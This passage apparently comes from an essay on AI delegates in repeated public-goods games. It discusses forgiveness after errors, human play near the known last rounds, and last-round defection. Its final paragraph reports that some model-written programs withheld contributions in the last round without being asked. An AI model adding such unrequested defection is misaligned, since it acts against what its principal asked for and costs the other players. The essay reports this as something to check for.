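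In the standard game, a mistake lowers contributions less sharply, but permanently. Suppose that four perfect matchers are giving 20 tokens each and one of them accidentally gives nothing in one round. Their average falls to 15 and stays there. Mistakes in the other direction can't make up for this, because nobody can give more than 20. If each delegate has a 5 per cent chance of giving nothing in any round, the average they intend to give falls to about 12.6 by round ten and eventually to zero. Generous delegates, which raise the amount they match by a quarter of its distance to 20, recover from the single accident, and with a 5 per cent error rate their average stays around 17.

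People also tend to look further back than the last round in games with random errors, according to Rossetti and Hilbe. In an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, participants kept cooperating after a partner's first refusal and stopped only after several. Evolutionary simulations usually favour a different rule, win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last move if it paid well and changes it otherwise. Rossetti and Hilbe find little sign that people use it. After a mistake, this rule returns to cooperation only once both players have refused, so people may find it hard to tell what a player using it intends. A delegate that plays with people should probably forgive in the way people do, even if another rule scores better in simulations.

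How much a delegate should forgive depends on how often mistakes happen, which the designer can measure in use, and on how many groups the delegate belongs to. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) studies players whose experience in one game affects how they play in another. A delegate can avoid this by keeping separate records for each group, but its human partners can't be relied on to do the same.

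### The last rounds

The late drop in contributions among experienced players has a counterpart in two-person games. Rossetti and Hilbe report that in longer two-person games, people cooperate until three or four rounds before a known end. In one online experiment, participants played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and cooperation held until round eight. The behavior of most of these players fits a simple rule of cooperating up to a chosen round unless the partner refuses first.

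A delegate could withhold its contribution in the last round. In a group where everyone else gives 20 tokens, this earns its principal 12 tokens and costs the other three 8 each. If all four delegates do it, each principal ends up with 12 fewer tokens than if all had contributed. A delegate that stops while the others are still contributing isn't reciprocating, even if it matched them in earlier rounds, so a principal who has asked for reciprocity should have to request this exception explicitly.

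She should also check that the model hasn't added it unasked. The programs that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote from selfish instructions contributed far more often than the other two models' programs in every round but the last. In the last round, Gemini's programs were slightly more likely than the others to contribute nothing.
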